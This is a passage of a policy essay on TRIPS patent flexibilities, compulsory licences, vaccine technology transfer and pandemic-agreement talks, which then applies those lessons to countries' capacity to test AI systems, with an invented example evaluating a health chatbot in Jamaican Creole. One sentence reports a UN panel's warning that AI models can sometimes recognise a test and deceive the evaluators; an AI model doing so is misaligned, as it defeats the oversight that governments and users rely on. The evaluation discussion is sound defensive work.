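The current text of TRIPS, the WTO's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (2017), requires members to grant patents in every field of technology for inventions that are new, involve an inventive step and have an industrial use. A patent must last at least 20 years from the application date. During that time the owner can stop others from making, using, selling or importing the product. Members can't exclude medicines as a class, though 40 countries did so before the Uruguay Round, according to Weber and Mills's *A one-time-only combination* (2010). A patent is valid only in the country that grants it, so a company has to apply wherever it wants protection.

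Developing countries had until 2000 to comply with TRIPS, and until 2005 to start granting product patents in fields they had previously excluded. India used the full period for medicines. Combinations of HIV drugs cost $10,000 to $15,000 per patient a year when companies first sold them in rich countries, and in 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered generic versions for about $350. *Medicine procurement and the use of flexibilities* (‘t Hoen, Veraldi and colleagues, 2018) reports that by 2008 generics, mainly from India, made up 95 percent by volume of the HIV medicines that international donors paid for. Much of the early fall in prices thus depended on India's extra time, which ran out in January 2005.

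### Later deadlines, stricter standards and cheaper imports

The WTO's *Extension of the Transition Period Under Article 66.1* (2021) gives members that the UN classes as least developed until 1 July 2034 to apply most of TRIPS, or until they leave that category if that comes first. Their separate exemption for medicines lasts until 1 January 2033, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *LDC Pharma IP Waiver Until 2033 Approved By WTO TRIPS Council* (2015).

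According to Third World Network, a campaigning research group, these countries had asked to keep the general exemption for 12 years after leaving the category, but the other members did not agree. A country can therefore lose its exemption by developing, whereas Article 5 countries keep their status under the ozone treaty however rich they become. The exemption does not cancel patents under a country's own law, so to benefit, the government has to change that law or declare that it will not enforce the patents.

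TRIPS does not define "new" or "inventive step", so each country decides how strict to be. This matters because drug companies often apply for further patents on new salts, crystal forms or doses of a medicine they already sell. India's law refuses patents on new forms of a known substance unless they work significantly better, and in 2013 its Supreme Court rejected a patent on a form of the cancer drug imatinib for that reason. Small countries find this freedom harder to use because applying it takes skilled examiners.

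Parallel importing means buying a company's own product in a country where it is cheaper and reselling it at home without the company's consent. If a company sells the same pills for $10 in one country and $4 in another, a wholesaler can buy them at $4 and undercut the $10 price. Under TRIPS, each member can decide whether to allow this. The company can respond by raising the lower price or limiting supplies to the cheaper country, so the method works best on a small scale.

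### How a government issues a compulsory licence

Article 31 sets the conditions for a compulsory licence. A government first identifies the patents and chooses its grounds. The WTO's *Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health* (2001), usually called the Doha Declaration, confirms that members may choose any grounds, so a licence does not require an emergency. The applicant must then normally ask the patent owner for a licence on reasonable commercial terms and allow a reasonable time for an answer. The government can skip this step in an emergency, or when the use is public and non-commercial, such as supplying state hospitals.

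The government considers each case on its merits and limits the compulsory licence to its purpose. The licence can't be exclusive, so the patent owner can go on selling the product, and production under the licence must mainly supply the home market. The owner receives "adequate remuneration", for which TRIPS gives no figure, and can ask a court or other independent authority to review both the licence and the payment. The government may have to end the licence once the circumstances that led to it have ended and are unlikely to return.

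Colombia recently went through these steps for dolutegravir, a standard HIV medicine. Its health ministry declared the drug a matter of public interest in October 2023, the patent authority granted a licence in April 2024, and the first generic shipment arrived in February 2025. The commerce ministry estimated that a month's supply cost about $141 for the branded drug and under $5 for the generic, according to *Colombia Secures Landmark Ruling on HIV Drug Access* (2026) by the campaign network Make Medicines Affordable. One of the network's partners helped defend the licence, but the figures come from the government.

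By August 2025 Colombia had bought nearly 820,000 bottles at an average of $4.97, or about $4 million in all. At the branded price they would have cost about $116 million, although the government would probably have bought fewer or negotiated a discount.

The patent owners, ViiV Healthcare and Shionogi, objected that the licence had no clear end date. In April 2026 the court of the Andean Community, a regional trade bloc, ruled unanimously that a public-interest licence does not need one if objective, verifiable conditions limit its duration. Three other challenges were still before Colombian courts in November. Besides a supplier, a government that issues a licence therefore needs lawyers to defend the licence for years afterwards.

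### Countries without factories

Colombia could buy its generics abroad. A country without factories has more difficulty if the medicine is also patented everywhere it could be made. A licence it issues covers only the patent in that country. The manufacturer needs a second licence in the exporting country, and Article 31(f) requires such a licence to be "predominantly for the supply of the domestic market", so a factory can export only a minority of its output under it. This was a problem for few countries as long as India granted no product patents on medicines. Carlos Correa (2002) warned in *Implications of the Doha Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health*, a paper for the World Health Organization, that generic sources of newer drugs would increasingly run out after 2005.

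The ministers at Doha told the WTO's TRIPS Council to find an "expeditious solution" by the end of 2002. Members agreed on one in August 2003 and decided in 2005 to write it into the treaty as Article 31bis, which took effect in January 2017. It lifts the domestic-market rule for medicines exported to countries that can't make them.

The importing government tells the WTO which product it needs and how much it expects to buy. Unless it is a least developed country, it must also show that it lacks the capacity to make the product. If the product is patented in that country, the government issues its own licence. The exporting government then licenses a manufacturer to make only that quantity and export all of it. The manufacturer has to label or mark the product and post the quantities and distinguishing features on a website before shipping. The patent owner is paid once, in the exporting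 country, according to what the licence is worth to the importer.

The WTO does not have to approve any of this. The requirements on quantities, labels and the website are meant to stop cheap medicines from being resold in rich countries. That is a reasonable worry, but the requirements also mean every purchase starts with a public announcement.

### Canada's shipment to Rwanda

Only one purchase under these rules has been completed. The aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) set out to test Canada's new export law, and the Canadian company Apotex agreed to make a tablet combining three HIV drugs.

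| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2004 | Canada passes its export law, which takes effect a year later |
| December 2004 | Apotex agrees to make the tablet |
| September 2005 | The Canadian cabinet adds it to the list of medicines that the law covers |
| Mid-2006 | The health regulator approves it |
| July 2007 | Apotex asks four patent owners for licences; Rwanda notifies the WTO that it expects to import 260,000 packs over two years |
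| 19 September 2007 | Canada grants a two-year licence covering nine patents and 15.6 million tablets |
| 4 October 2007 | Canada notifies the WTO |
| September 2008 | Apotex sends the first shipment, about 7 million tablets |
| September 2009 | Apotex sends the second and last shipment |

Apotex's *Canadian Made Life Saving HIV/AIDS Drug Heading to Africa* (2008) states that the first shipment would benefit 21,000 people. At the usual two tablets a day, treating that many people for a year would take almost all of the 15.6 million tablets. The first shipment would have treated fewer than 10,000 people for a year.

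The licence took about ten weeks from Apotex's first formal request to the patent owners. Most of the earlier delay came from Canada's own rules and the search for a buyer. Canada had added requirements that were not in the WTO decision, including the list of medicines, the two-year limit and a request to the patent owners even in an emergency. Weber and Mills found that informal talks with the owners had already taken about six months, and that three of the four would not agree without further conditions.

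Finding a country was even harder. Developing countries told MSF they did not want to identify themselves because of pressure from drug companies and the World Bank. Rwanda came forward only after the Clinton Foundation put it in touch with Apotex. This obstacle comes from the WTO's rules, not just Canada's. A government seeking legal access to an AI model could face it too if it had to announce each request.

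Rwanda probably did not need the system. Apotex first quoted its own cost of $0.405 per tablet, while a similar Indian combination cost $0.14 (Hestermeyer 2007, *Canadian-made Drugs for Rwanda*), a difference of about $4.1 million on 15.6 million tablets. India's new patent law did not yet affect the Indian version, and it was unclear whether any of the patents applied in Rwanda. Apotex later charged only for ingredients, found cheaper supplies and won Rwanda's tender. It then said it would not use the Canadian system again, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Last Cheaper AIDS Medicines For Rwanda Under WTO* (2009).

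Use is therefore low partly because need was low, since Indian factories could go on making many older HIV drugs and companies later licensed newer ones voluntarily. But when Bolivia notified the WTO in 2021 that it wanted COVID-19 vaccines from another Canadian company, Canada never granted the licence. The WTO received no notifications under the system in 2025, according to its secretariat's report for that year. Members that have not accepted Article 31bis can still rely on the 2003 decision, and members keep extending the deadline for accepting the amendment. *Analysis of Intellectual Property Issues Ahead of the WTO 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), from the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, argues that members should find out why some have not accepted it instead of routinely extending the deadline.

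### How often governments use the flexibilities

The other flexibilities have been used much more often than the Rwandan case suggests. 't Hoen and colleagues collected patent letters, licences and other documents, many from agencies that buy medicines, and found 176 instances of possible use in 89 countries between 2001 and 2016. They counted actual uses, government announcements, company applications, and declarations that no relevant patent existed.

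| Measure | Instances, 2001–2016 |
|---|---|
| Compulsory licence | 48 |
| Licence for public non-commercial use | 52 |
| Exemption for least developed countries | 40 |
| Research exception | 3 |
| Parallel importing | 1 |
| Declaration that no patent applied | 26 |
| Import approval without reference to patents | 6 |

The last two rows are not really TRIPS flexibilities. In 22 of the 26 declarations, a relevant patent did exist in the country, but the generic medicines were bought anyway. Without these rows, the total is 144.

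Of the 100 licences, 81 went ahead, or about five a year worldwide. In 11 of the other 19 cases, the threat of a licence won a concession from the patent owner, who offered a lower price or a donation in six and agreed to a voluntary licence in five. The remaining eight mostly failed on legal or procedural grounds. So in 92 of the 100 cases the government either carried out the licence or got something in return for dropping it. That rate is high, but the count can't include governments that wanted a licence and were too worried to propose one.

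Over three-quarters of the instances concerned HIV and related diseases, and only 12 concerned cancer. Use peaked between 2004 and 2008, when donors such as the Global Fund were paying for HIV treatment and encouraging governments to use the flexibilities. It fell as companies began to license HIV drugs voluntarily, especially after the Medicines Patent Pool began negotiating such licences in 2010. Governments have used the flexibilities much less for other diseases, for which donor money and voluntary licences were both scarcer.

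The database behind the study grew from 72 cases in 2009 to 178 by 2018, partly because researchers found older cases, according to Medicines Law & Policy's *New Database Documents the Power of TRIPS Flexibilities*. Recent licences include Colombia's and one that a Russian appeal court reportedly granted to the drug maker Promomed for dolutegravir in November 2026 (ITPCru, *Russia*, 2026). In India, the Kerala High Court held in September that the central government may use a patent to make very expensive medicines and sell them non-commercially, but it left the decision to the government (Jennath, *Centre Can Invoke S.100 Patents Act To Make Exorbitantly Priced Patented Drugs*, 2026).

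### Trade pressure and stricter deals

Most of the successful purchases of HIV drugs were made with little publicity. Middle-income countries that issued licences publicly often faced retaliation. When Thailand licensed an HIV drug made by Abbott Laboratories, the company refused to launch several newer medicines there. The United States put Thailand on its Priority Watch List, which stalls bilateral trade talks, in 2007, and did so again in 2008 after Thailand licensed three cancer drugs. In 2009 American officials welcomed Thailand's intention to reduce "uncertainty" about licences.

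India's 2012 licence for a cancer drug led to a special review by the US trade representative. In 2016 Colombia considered licensing imatinib, and American officials threatened to withdraw money for its peace process. Colombia did not issue that licence, but eight years later it issued one for dolutegravir, which suggests that pressure can delay a government without stopping it permanently.

Publicity has sometimes helped developing countries instead. In 1998 a South African industry association and a group of mainly multinational drug companies sued the government over a law on access to medicines. Protests spread worldwide, and the companies dropped the case in 2001. That autumn, after anthrax attacks, the US government itself threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, which made it harder to argue that countries with an HIV epidemic should not override drug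 patents. The Doha Declaration followed within weeks.

Bilateral trade deals can remove the flexibilities more permanently. TRIPS sets a minimum, so a country may promise stricter protection in exchange for better access to a large market. Campaigners call such terms "TRIPS-plus". They can include longer patents, limits on the grounds for compulsory licences, and exclusive rights over clinical trial data, which may delay a generic even when no patent covers the drug. TRIPS also requires members to extend any advantage they give one country's patent owners to patent owners from every other member, so a concession to the United States usually benefits Swiss and Japanese companies too.

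WTO members also disagree about "non-violation" complaints, in which one government claims that another has deprived it of expected benefits without breaking any rule. Members repeatedly extended a moratorium on such complaints over TRIPS. *The Future of the TRIPS Agreement Non-Violation / Situation Complaint Moratorium* (2026) reports that Colombia has argued for making the moratorium permanent, because a government could otherwise challenge price controls on medicines even where patent protection works properly. Article 31bis already rules out these complaints against countries that use its export system.

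### The argument about innovation

Patent owners argue that allowing cheap copies will lead to fewer new medicines in the future. Drugs cost much more to develop than to copy, so a company that expects governments to license its successful drugs has less reason to pay for research that may fail. The Doha Declaration itself states that patents are important for developing new medicines.

There is good evidence that drug companies respond to expected sales. Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn found in 2004 that companies introduced more new drugs in the United States for categories with growing potential markets. But sales in poor countries add little to most companies' income. Margaret Kyle and Anita McGahan found in 2012 that patent protection in rich countries was associated with more research on the diseases common there, while its spread to poorer countries was not followed by more research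 on diseases found mainly in those countries. Companies have also licensed their patents voluntarily for use in developing countries. By the end of 2017, the Medicines Patent Pool's licences covered at least 87 percent of adults with HIV in those countries, and the companies would probably not have agreed to these licences if they had expected to lose much revenue.

The argument is stronger for countries such as Brazil, Thailand and Colombia, because their markets are larger and other buyers may demand the same low prices. Companies also worry about precedent. Weber and Mills cite an industry representative who said that Canada's patent rules mattered mainly as an example to developing countries. We can learn little from a few licences for HIV drugs about what would happen if large middle-income countries licensed every expensive new cancer drug.

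Licensing can also increase invention in the country that does it. Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena found in 2012 that American inventors patented about 20 percent more in chemical fields where the United States had licensed German-owned patents to American firms after the First World War. However, the American chemical industry was already able to learn from those patents, and many countries' drug industries lack that ability.

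### The 2022 decision on COVID-19 vaccines

In October 2020 India and South Africa proposed suspending several kinds of intellectual property protection for products used to prevent, contain or treat COVID-19. WTO members argued over the proposal until June 2022, when they adopted a much narrower decision. It covers only vaccines, confirms that governments may override patents on them, and lets eligible countries export any share of what they make. It also clarifies that protections for clinical trial data need not stop a licensed manufacturer from supplying a vaccine. Countries can use the decision until 17 June 2027, and must tell the WTO if they do.

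Apparently no government has used the WTO's June 2022 decision on COVID-19 vaccine patents. The South Centre's *TRIPS Matrix* (2024) recorded no notification under the decision as of November 2024, and the WTO secretariat received none in 2025. By the time of the decision, the world no longer had a shortage of vaccines, so governments had little reason to start a legal dispute over them. WTO members could not agree to extend the decision to treatments and tests, for which some countries still wanted cheaper supplies. Even during the shortage, a licence would not have given a new manufacturer the know-how to make the vaccines.

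## Why a licence without know-how was not enough

In October 2020 the vaccine company Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, and it later narrowed the promise to a list of poorer countries. That gave manufacturers there much of what a compulsory licence would have given them, without a legal fight. None of them brought a copy of the vaccine to market. Moderna had not shared its know-how, the practical skill and unpublished knowledge that a patent does not convey.

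### What a vaccine maker needs besides permission

To copy a tablet, a generic company often needs little more than permission. Its chemists can analyse the original, and if the copy delivers the same amount of the drug to the blood, regulators will usually approve it without new trials of its effectiveness. Vaccines are harder to copy because small changes in manufacturing can change how well they protect people, so regulators judge the process as well as the product.

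An mRNA vaccine such as Moderna's carries genetic instructions that cells use to make a harmless piece of a virus. To make it, a factory grows a DNA template in bacteria, uses enzymes to copy it into mRNA and purifies the result. The factory then mixes the mRNA with fats to form particles small enough to enter cells, and fills vials under sterile conditions. Patents and papers describe these steps but leave out much of the process data, such as the mixing speeds that work at a larger scale or the impurities that spoil a batch. A newcomer has to learn these details by trial and error or from someone who already knows them.

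The factory also needs machines, trained staff and laboratory tests to show that each batch matches the last. A regulator then has to inspect all of this. The World Health Organization (WHO) grades national regulators on four levels, and agencies such as UNICEF buy only vaccines that WHO has approved through its own review. A factory under a weak regulator could therefore make a good vaccine but find few buyers abroad.

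When the mRNA companies set up plants in developing countries, they kept most of this know-how at home. The local plants typically only filled vials with ingredients from Europe, according to *The Future of Epidemic and Pandemic Vaccines*. A manager at Bio-Manguinhos, a state-owned Brazilian vaccine maker, told Herder and Benavides (2024) that it turned down such an arrangement with Pfizer because Brazil wanted to make the active ingredient itself (*'Our project, your problem?'*).

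### What rich countries promised the poorest

TRIPS addresses know-how in Article 66.2, which requires developed countries to give their companies and institutions incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries, so that those countries can build a "sound and viable technological base". JURIST's *Article 66.2 of TRIPS Agreement* (2021) separates the obligation to provide incentives from the objective of building that base. A government that offers a tax break no company uses has arguably met the obligation without getting any closer to the objective.

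Developed countries report to the WTO on what they have done to promote technology transfer. Suerie Moon, then a doctoral researcher at Harvard, reviewed the reports for 1999–2007. The WTO has no official list of developed countries, so she used OECD and World Bank classifications to decide which ones counted. Only 21 of these countries had filed individual reports, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Panel policy answers needed to boost technology transfer to LDCs* (2008). Governments had not agreed on a definition of technology transfer, so their reports were hard to compare. *Assessing Reporting Obligations under TRIPS Article 66.2*, a chapter from Lund University, notes that the reports covered health, biodiversity, climate and energy.

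In a follow-up, *Meaningful Technology Transfer to LDCs*, Moon (2011) found little evidence that Article 66.2 had led to significant incentives beyond business as usual. She also concluded that the reports did not work for monitoring governments. The ozone fund deals with a similar problem by subtracting what a company would have spent anyway. Nobody does that calculation for Article 66.2, so a government can list aid it was already giving.

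Governments could do more than offer incentives, because they pay for much of the research. The United States spent billions of dollars on COVID-19 vaccines. But Herder and Benavides point out that public funders seldom require companies to manufacture in particular places or charge particular prices, and that the money has usually been spent by the time other countries ask for the technology.

### Rebuilding a vaccine in Cape Town

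In April 2021 WHO invited companies to host a centre that would teach manufacturers in developing countries to make mRNA vaccines. In June it chose a South African consortium. Afrigen, a small biotechnology company in Cape Town, would develop the process and train the others. Biovac, a vaccine maker partly owned by the state, would be the first to receive it, and the South African Medical Research Council would coordinate research. The Medicines Patent Pool, which had until then mainly negotiated drug licences, raised the money and drew up the contracts.

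The consortium had planned for an established mRNA company to share its technology, but Pfizer, BioNTech, Moderna and CureVac all declined. "They didn't even want to talk," Afrigen's chief executive, Petro Terblanche, told Herder and Benavides, who interviewed 35 people involved with the programme. Afrigen therefore had to put the vaccine together from other sources.

| What Afrigen needed | Where it came from |
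|---|---|
| mRNA sequence and lipid composition | Public information about Moderna's vaccine |
| DNA template | University of the Witwatersrand, with help from a US government vaccine laboratory, which also trained Afrigen staff |
| Machine for forming the particles | A Canadian company at first, then a different machine that was cheaper to run |
| Animal tests | A laboratory in Marseille; a contractor in India for safety studies |
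| Manufacturing process and 14 laboratory tests | Afrigen's own development work |

Afrigen had a vaccine candidate within six months. Turning it into a process that other companies could repeat took much longer. Biovac completed the first transfer in September 2024, according to WHO's *The mRNA vaccine technology transfer programme*, and Afrigen did not receive its accreditation for good manufacturing practice until May 2026. By October 2026, four companies had shown that they could run the process in their own plants. The Medicines Patent Pool expects three more to do so by the end of the year and another six by mid-2027.

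The batches are still small. Medicines Patent Pool's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists batch sizes of one litre at Biovac and 100 millilitres each at Sinergium in Argentina and BioE in India. A litre typically yields about five grams of mRNA, and Moderna's original vaccine used 100 micrograms per dose. One litre would make about 50,000 doses before losses, and 100 millilitres about 5,000. The programme's 2030 target is for its members to be able to make 1.9 billion doses in a pandemic.

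No partner has an approved vaccine from the programme to sell. Demand for COVID-19 vaccines has shrunk, and the programme has stopped clinical development of Afrigen's candidate. Partners are working on vaccines for other diseases instead. Sinergium, for example, is developing H5N1 bird flu vaccines, which are still at the preclinical stage.

Some participants blamed part of the delay on the programme's organisation. The Medicines Patent Pool set up a five-person transfer unit, so knowledge went from Afrigen through the pool to the recipient. Amin Khan of Afrigen, who had over 30 years in the industry, argued that the people teaching a process should work in the plant that uses it. Donors also added conditions. Germany paid for a post at Afrigen open only to German or French nationals, which Afrigen could not fill.

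Patents may also stop some partners from selling what they learn to make, whereas Moderna's pledge gave companies permission without the ability to make the vaccine. In the 15 countries linked to the programme, 56 of the 159 mRNA patent filings since 2006 came in 2020–2022. The pool gives its partners an overview of patents but does not guarantee that they may sell their products.

### Licences that companies chose to give

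The Medicines Patent Pool has had much more success with its original work. Unitaid, a global health agency, created it in 2010 to ask drug companies to license their patents voluntarily, so that generic manufacturers could supply poorer countries. By the end of 2025, 22 companies and institutions had licensed 44 products through the pool, and its licensees had supplied 62 billion doses to 148 countries, according to the pool's *From Innovation to Access*. The pool has fewer than 50 staff.

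At roughly one pill a day, those doses are enough to treat about 168 million people for a year. But patients would have got many of the same medicines without the pool, for example where no patent applied or a company licensed generics directly. The pool therefore also publishes estimates that compare the world with and without its licences.

| 2010–2025 | Everything licensees supplied | Added by the pool's licences |
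|---|---|---|
| Patient-years of treatment | 168 million | 6.7 million |
| HIV treatment failures averted | 21 million | 540,000 |
| Deaths averted | 2.2 million | 62,000 |

The first column assumes that patients would otherwise have had no treatment, so the second is the fairer measure. Its figures are only 3 to 4 percent as large, but 62,000 deaths averted is still a lot for such a small organisation. The pool also estimates that its licences saved buyers $2.6 billion.

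These licences worked without much teaching because Indian generic companies already had chemists, factories and experience with regulators. Manufacturers could also count on orders, because HIV patients take their medicine every day for life and donors pay for much of it. Generic versions of more complicated products have taken longer to arrive. In 2022 the pool licensed cabotegravir, a long-acting injection that prevents HIV, but it was not among the new products that licensees began supplying in 2023–2025. Making a generic version of such an injection requires different equipment and long comparison studies.

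The pool also needs companies to agree. Its head lawyer, Chan Park, told Herder and Benavides that it can only "ask nicely", and ask again if a company refuses. Companies' licences often leave out countries such as Brazil, which could manufacture the drugs themselves and are valuable markets.

### Virus samples in return for vaccines

Developing countries had influenza virus samples that the rest of the world needed. In early 2007 Indonesia, which had many human cases of H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending samples to WHO's laboratories. Its health minister had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and feared that Indonesians would not be able to afford it. Scientists use such samples to track how the virus is changing and to choose strains for vaccines, so Indonesia's refusal weakened preparations for a pandemic everywhere.

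WHO's members settled the dispute in May 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries share samples of influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic. Manufacturers that use WHO's influenza laboratory network pay an annual contribution towards preparedness in countries where it is weak. WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework* also describes separate advance agreements in which manufacturers promise WHO set percentages of their vaccines, antiviral drugs or tests during the next influenza pandemic.

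The money has had some effect. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports $350 million collected and 86 countries supported. Egypt's drug regulator credits the framework with helping it become the first in Africa to reach the third of WHO's four levels for both medicines and vaccines. Anne Huvos, who runs the framework's secretariat, acknowledges the funds are limited and only supplement other sources (Huvos, 2026, *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat*).

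The vaccine promises are harder to judge because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011, so nobody has had to deliver. WHO has signed more than 100 supply agreements and secured about 11 percent of future pandemic vaccine production. If factories made 4 billion doses in the first year, that share would be 440 million, or two doses each for 220 million people. But governments could block exports, as India did with COVID-19 vaccines in 2021 when its own cases surged.

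Virus samples are also less valuable than they were. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine from a genetic sequence that Chinese scientists had published online, without needing a sample of the virus. A country can't bargain with a sample once its sequence is freely available, and local test data for AI could lose value in the same way if a country published it before negotiating.

### The Pandemic Agreement's missing annex

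Governments are now trying to extend the influenza bargain to other diseases. WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but countries can't sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on the terms for sharing pathogens and benefits. During a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would be asked to set aside 20 percent of their production of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests for WHO, and to donate at least half of that. The agreement is weaker on technology transfer, because companies share know-how only on terms they accept.

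Negotiators missed their first deadline in May 2026, and WHO's members gave them another year. In July the Africa Group and the European Union proposed rival plans. Both included a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, recognised databases for genetic sequences and legally binding contracts (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). They differed on where to keep samples and data, the conditions for sharing them, and when companies using them would owe something in return.

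The contracts are the hardest issue. A treaty binds governments, but companies own the vaccines, and a company has no obligations to WHO until it signs a contract. In December 2025, more than 80 countries, mainly African states and a wider alliance of developing countries, submitted draft contracts. Negotiators disagree about whether the annex should include complete standard contracts or only minimum terms that WHO would use to negotiate with each manufacturer. With standard contracts, WHO would not have to bargain in the middle of an emergency. Minimum terms would be easier to adapt to different companies, but each company would have more room to reduce its obligations.

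*Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the September round stressed the need for contracts. Negotiators had still not agreed on what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential or on which laboratories and databases would take part, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). They met again in November and still aim to finish for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). But the United States, home to Moderna and Pfizer, left WHO in January 2026.

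### Where know-how did change hands

Transfer has gone best when the owner of the know-how was willing to teach, the recipient already had skilled staff, and customers kept buying. AstraZeneca agreed to share its COVID-19 vaccine process with Bio-Manguinhos, which had been making vaccines for decades. In February 2022, about eight months after signing the transfer agreement, Bio-Manguinhos delivered its first doses made entirely in Brazil. AstraZeneca's vaccine uses older technology than mRNA, which explains some of the difference from Afrigen in Cape Town, but Afrigen also spent its first years working out things that an mRNA company could have shown it.

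Nuclear suppliers found that teaching in person mattered too, as when Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until its enrichment plant worked.

A recent agreement in Nigeria has similar advantages on a smaller scale. The South Korean company SD Biosensor licensed its rapid-test technology through WHO and the Medicines Patent Pool, and in May 2025 the two organisations chose the Nigerian company Codix Bio as the first to receive it. SD Biosensor had developed the technology for COVID-19, but Codix is starting with malaria tests, which Nigeria needs every year. Codix has since met the Nigerian regulator's manufacturing standards.

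Steady demand is the condition emergency programmes most easily neglect. Some companies that took part in WHO's earlier training centre for influenza vaccines later stopped production. Martin Friede, who coordinated WHO's vaccine research, told Herder and Benavides that he would consider the mRNA programme a success if a handful of its manufacturers ended up making vaccines. The Medicines Patent Pool had expected the programme to support itself by 2026, but the programme now needs €25 million more for 2027–2030.

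Biovac is relying mainly on ordinary vaccines for its income. Its new Cape Town plant, due in 2028, will make oral cholera vaccine first and then vaccines against polio, pneumonia and meningitis (Burger, 2026, *AfDB provides $15m to Biovac for new multi-vaccine production facility*). The EU's investment bank is lending another €75 million for the expansion (ABC News, 2026, *South Africa's Biovac aims to dramatically increase vaccine production*). Regular orders for these vaccines would let Biovac keep the trained staff it would need to make an mRNA vaccine in the next pandemic.

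## What a country needs in order to test AI systems

A health ministry can test an AI product that nobody in the country could build, just as a drug regulator can check a vaccine it could not make. But, like Afrigen in Cape Town, the ministry needs access to things only the developer has and people with practical skill. Many countries have neither, according to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, who said in November 2026 that they cannot test models developed elsewhere or prepare for incidents such as cyber breaches (Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026)).

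### The parts of AI safety capacity

| Part | What it does | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Turn a worry into a test, run it and interpret the results | The government relies on the developer's account |
| Computing power | Runs open-weight models and automated grading | Evaluators can test only models that somebody else hosts |
| Model access | Lets evaluators question the model before release and after each update | The public meets the faults first |
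| General tests | Measure abilities and refusals that matter everywhere, such as help with pathogens | Nobody can compare one model with another |
| Local tests | Check answers in the languages and settings where people will use the product | English scores stand in for local ones |
| Incident reporting | Collects failures from clinics, banks and users | Rare faults look like isolated accidents |
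| Cyber response teams | Contain attacks, restore systems and warn others | One breach spreads to other networks |
| A regulator | Blocks, restricts or withdraws a product | Test results change nothing |

Computing power is a smaller obstacle than it may seem, because testing a model takes far less of it than training one. Putting a few thousand questions to a hosted model costs little. An open-weight model with a trillion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter, or a server with roughly eight top-end chips. A ministry can rent such a server by the hour. Testing for dangerous capabilities takes more computing power and specialists who are harder to find, and some of those tests would be risky to share.

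Access is harder to get because it depends on the developer. In 2024 the British and American institutes tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, under voluntary agreements. The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, in 2025. In July 2026 the panel reported that government experts mostly receive "the testing data that developers choose to share", according to Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them*. The panel also warned that models can sometimes recognise a test and deceive the people running it. The Next Web (2026) reported from the same document that poorer countries may be unable to inspect or audit the systems they depend on.

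Access to a model matters before release, when the developer can still change it. It also matters afterwards, because companies update hosted models and a test result applies only to the version tested.

Incident reporting catches faults that are too rare for tests to find reliably. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand questions, a test of 600 questions has a 55 percent chance of missing the fault. But if the public asks it 10,000 questions a day, it will give about ten dangerous answers in that time. Someone has to collect the complaints from different clinics and notice that they describe the same fault.

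### A health chatbot in Jamaican Creole

Suppose a company offers Jamaica's health ministry a chatbot that answers medical questions by text message. Most Jamaicans speak Jamaican Creole, also called Patois, but the company has tested the chatbot only in standard English. The figures in this example are invented.

Because "Is it safe?" is too vague to test, the ministry asks how often the chatbot gives advice that a nurse would call dangerous, and how often it tells people with an emergency to go to hospital. It sets limits before seeing any results, so that nobody can adjust them to suit a product they already want. At most 1 percent of answers may be dangerous, and the chatbot must tell at least 95 percent of people with an emergency to go to hospital.

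Nurses who speak Creole then write 600 questions based on what patients really ask, including 100 that describe emergencies. A list translated from English would miss much of the difficulty. In Jamaica "foot" can mean the whole leg, so a woman who writes that her foot is swollen may have a swollen calf, which can be a sign of a blood clot. A chatbot that reads "foot" in the standard English sense might suggest looser shoes. The nurses also write each question in standard English, to tell trouble with Creole apart from gaps in medical knowledge. They don't show the company the list, because the company could train the chatbot on it.

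The evaluators put the questions to the product the public would use, with the company's instructions and filters in place, because the model may behave differently without them. Two nurses grade every answer and record whether the chatbot understood the question, and a third settles disagreements. Grading 1,200 answers at three minutes each takes the two nurses 120 hours in total, while the computing might cost a few dollars.

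| | Standard English | Jamaican Creole |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 600 | 600 |
| Questions the chatbot understood | 594 | 480 |
| Dangerous answers | 6 (1%) | 24 (4%) |
| Emergencies sent to hospital, out of 100 | 97 | 78 |

The chatbot fails in Creole because its true rate of dangerous answers is probably between 3 and 6 percent, allowing for chance in the choice of questions, and even 3 percent is over the limit. The English result is less clear, because a chatbot with a true rate as high as 2 percent could give six dangerous answers in 600. The nurses would have to see about 300 answers in a row without a dangerous one to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1 percent.

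The emergencies show why the nurses recorded comprehension. In 15 of the 22 emergencies that the chatbot missed in Creole, it gave a vague reply that had little to do with the question. The nurses did not mark those replies as dangerous advice, so a test that counted only dangerous advice would not have counted them.

The ministry could now reject the product, allow it only for booking appointments, or ask the company to pass any message about chest pain, bleeding or swelling to a nurse. After a fix, the evaluators would need new questions, because the company would have learned from the old failures. They would also have to test again whenever the company changed the model. Evaluators in other countries with English-based creoles could adapt some of the questions, but the questions would be of little use in Haiti, where the creole takes most of its vocabulary from French.

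A good result would show that the answers were sound, but not that patients did better. Evidence about the effect on patients is scarce everywhere. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) found that only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measured its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

### Model safeguards in other languages

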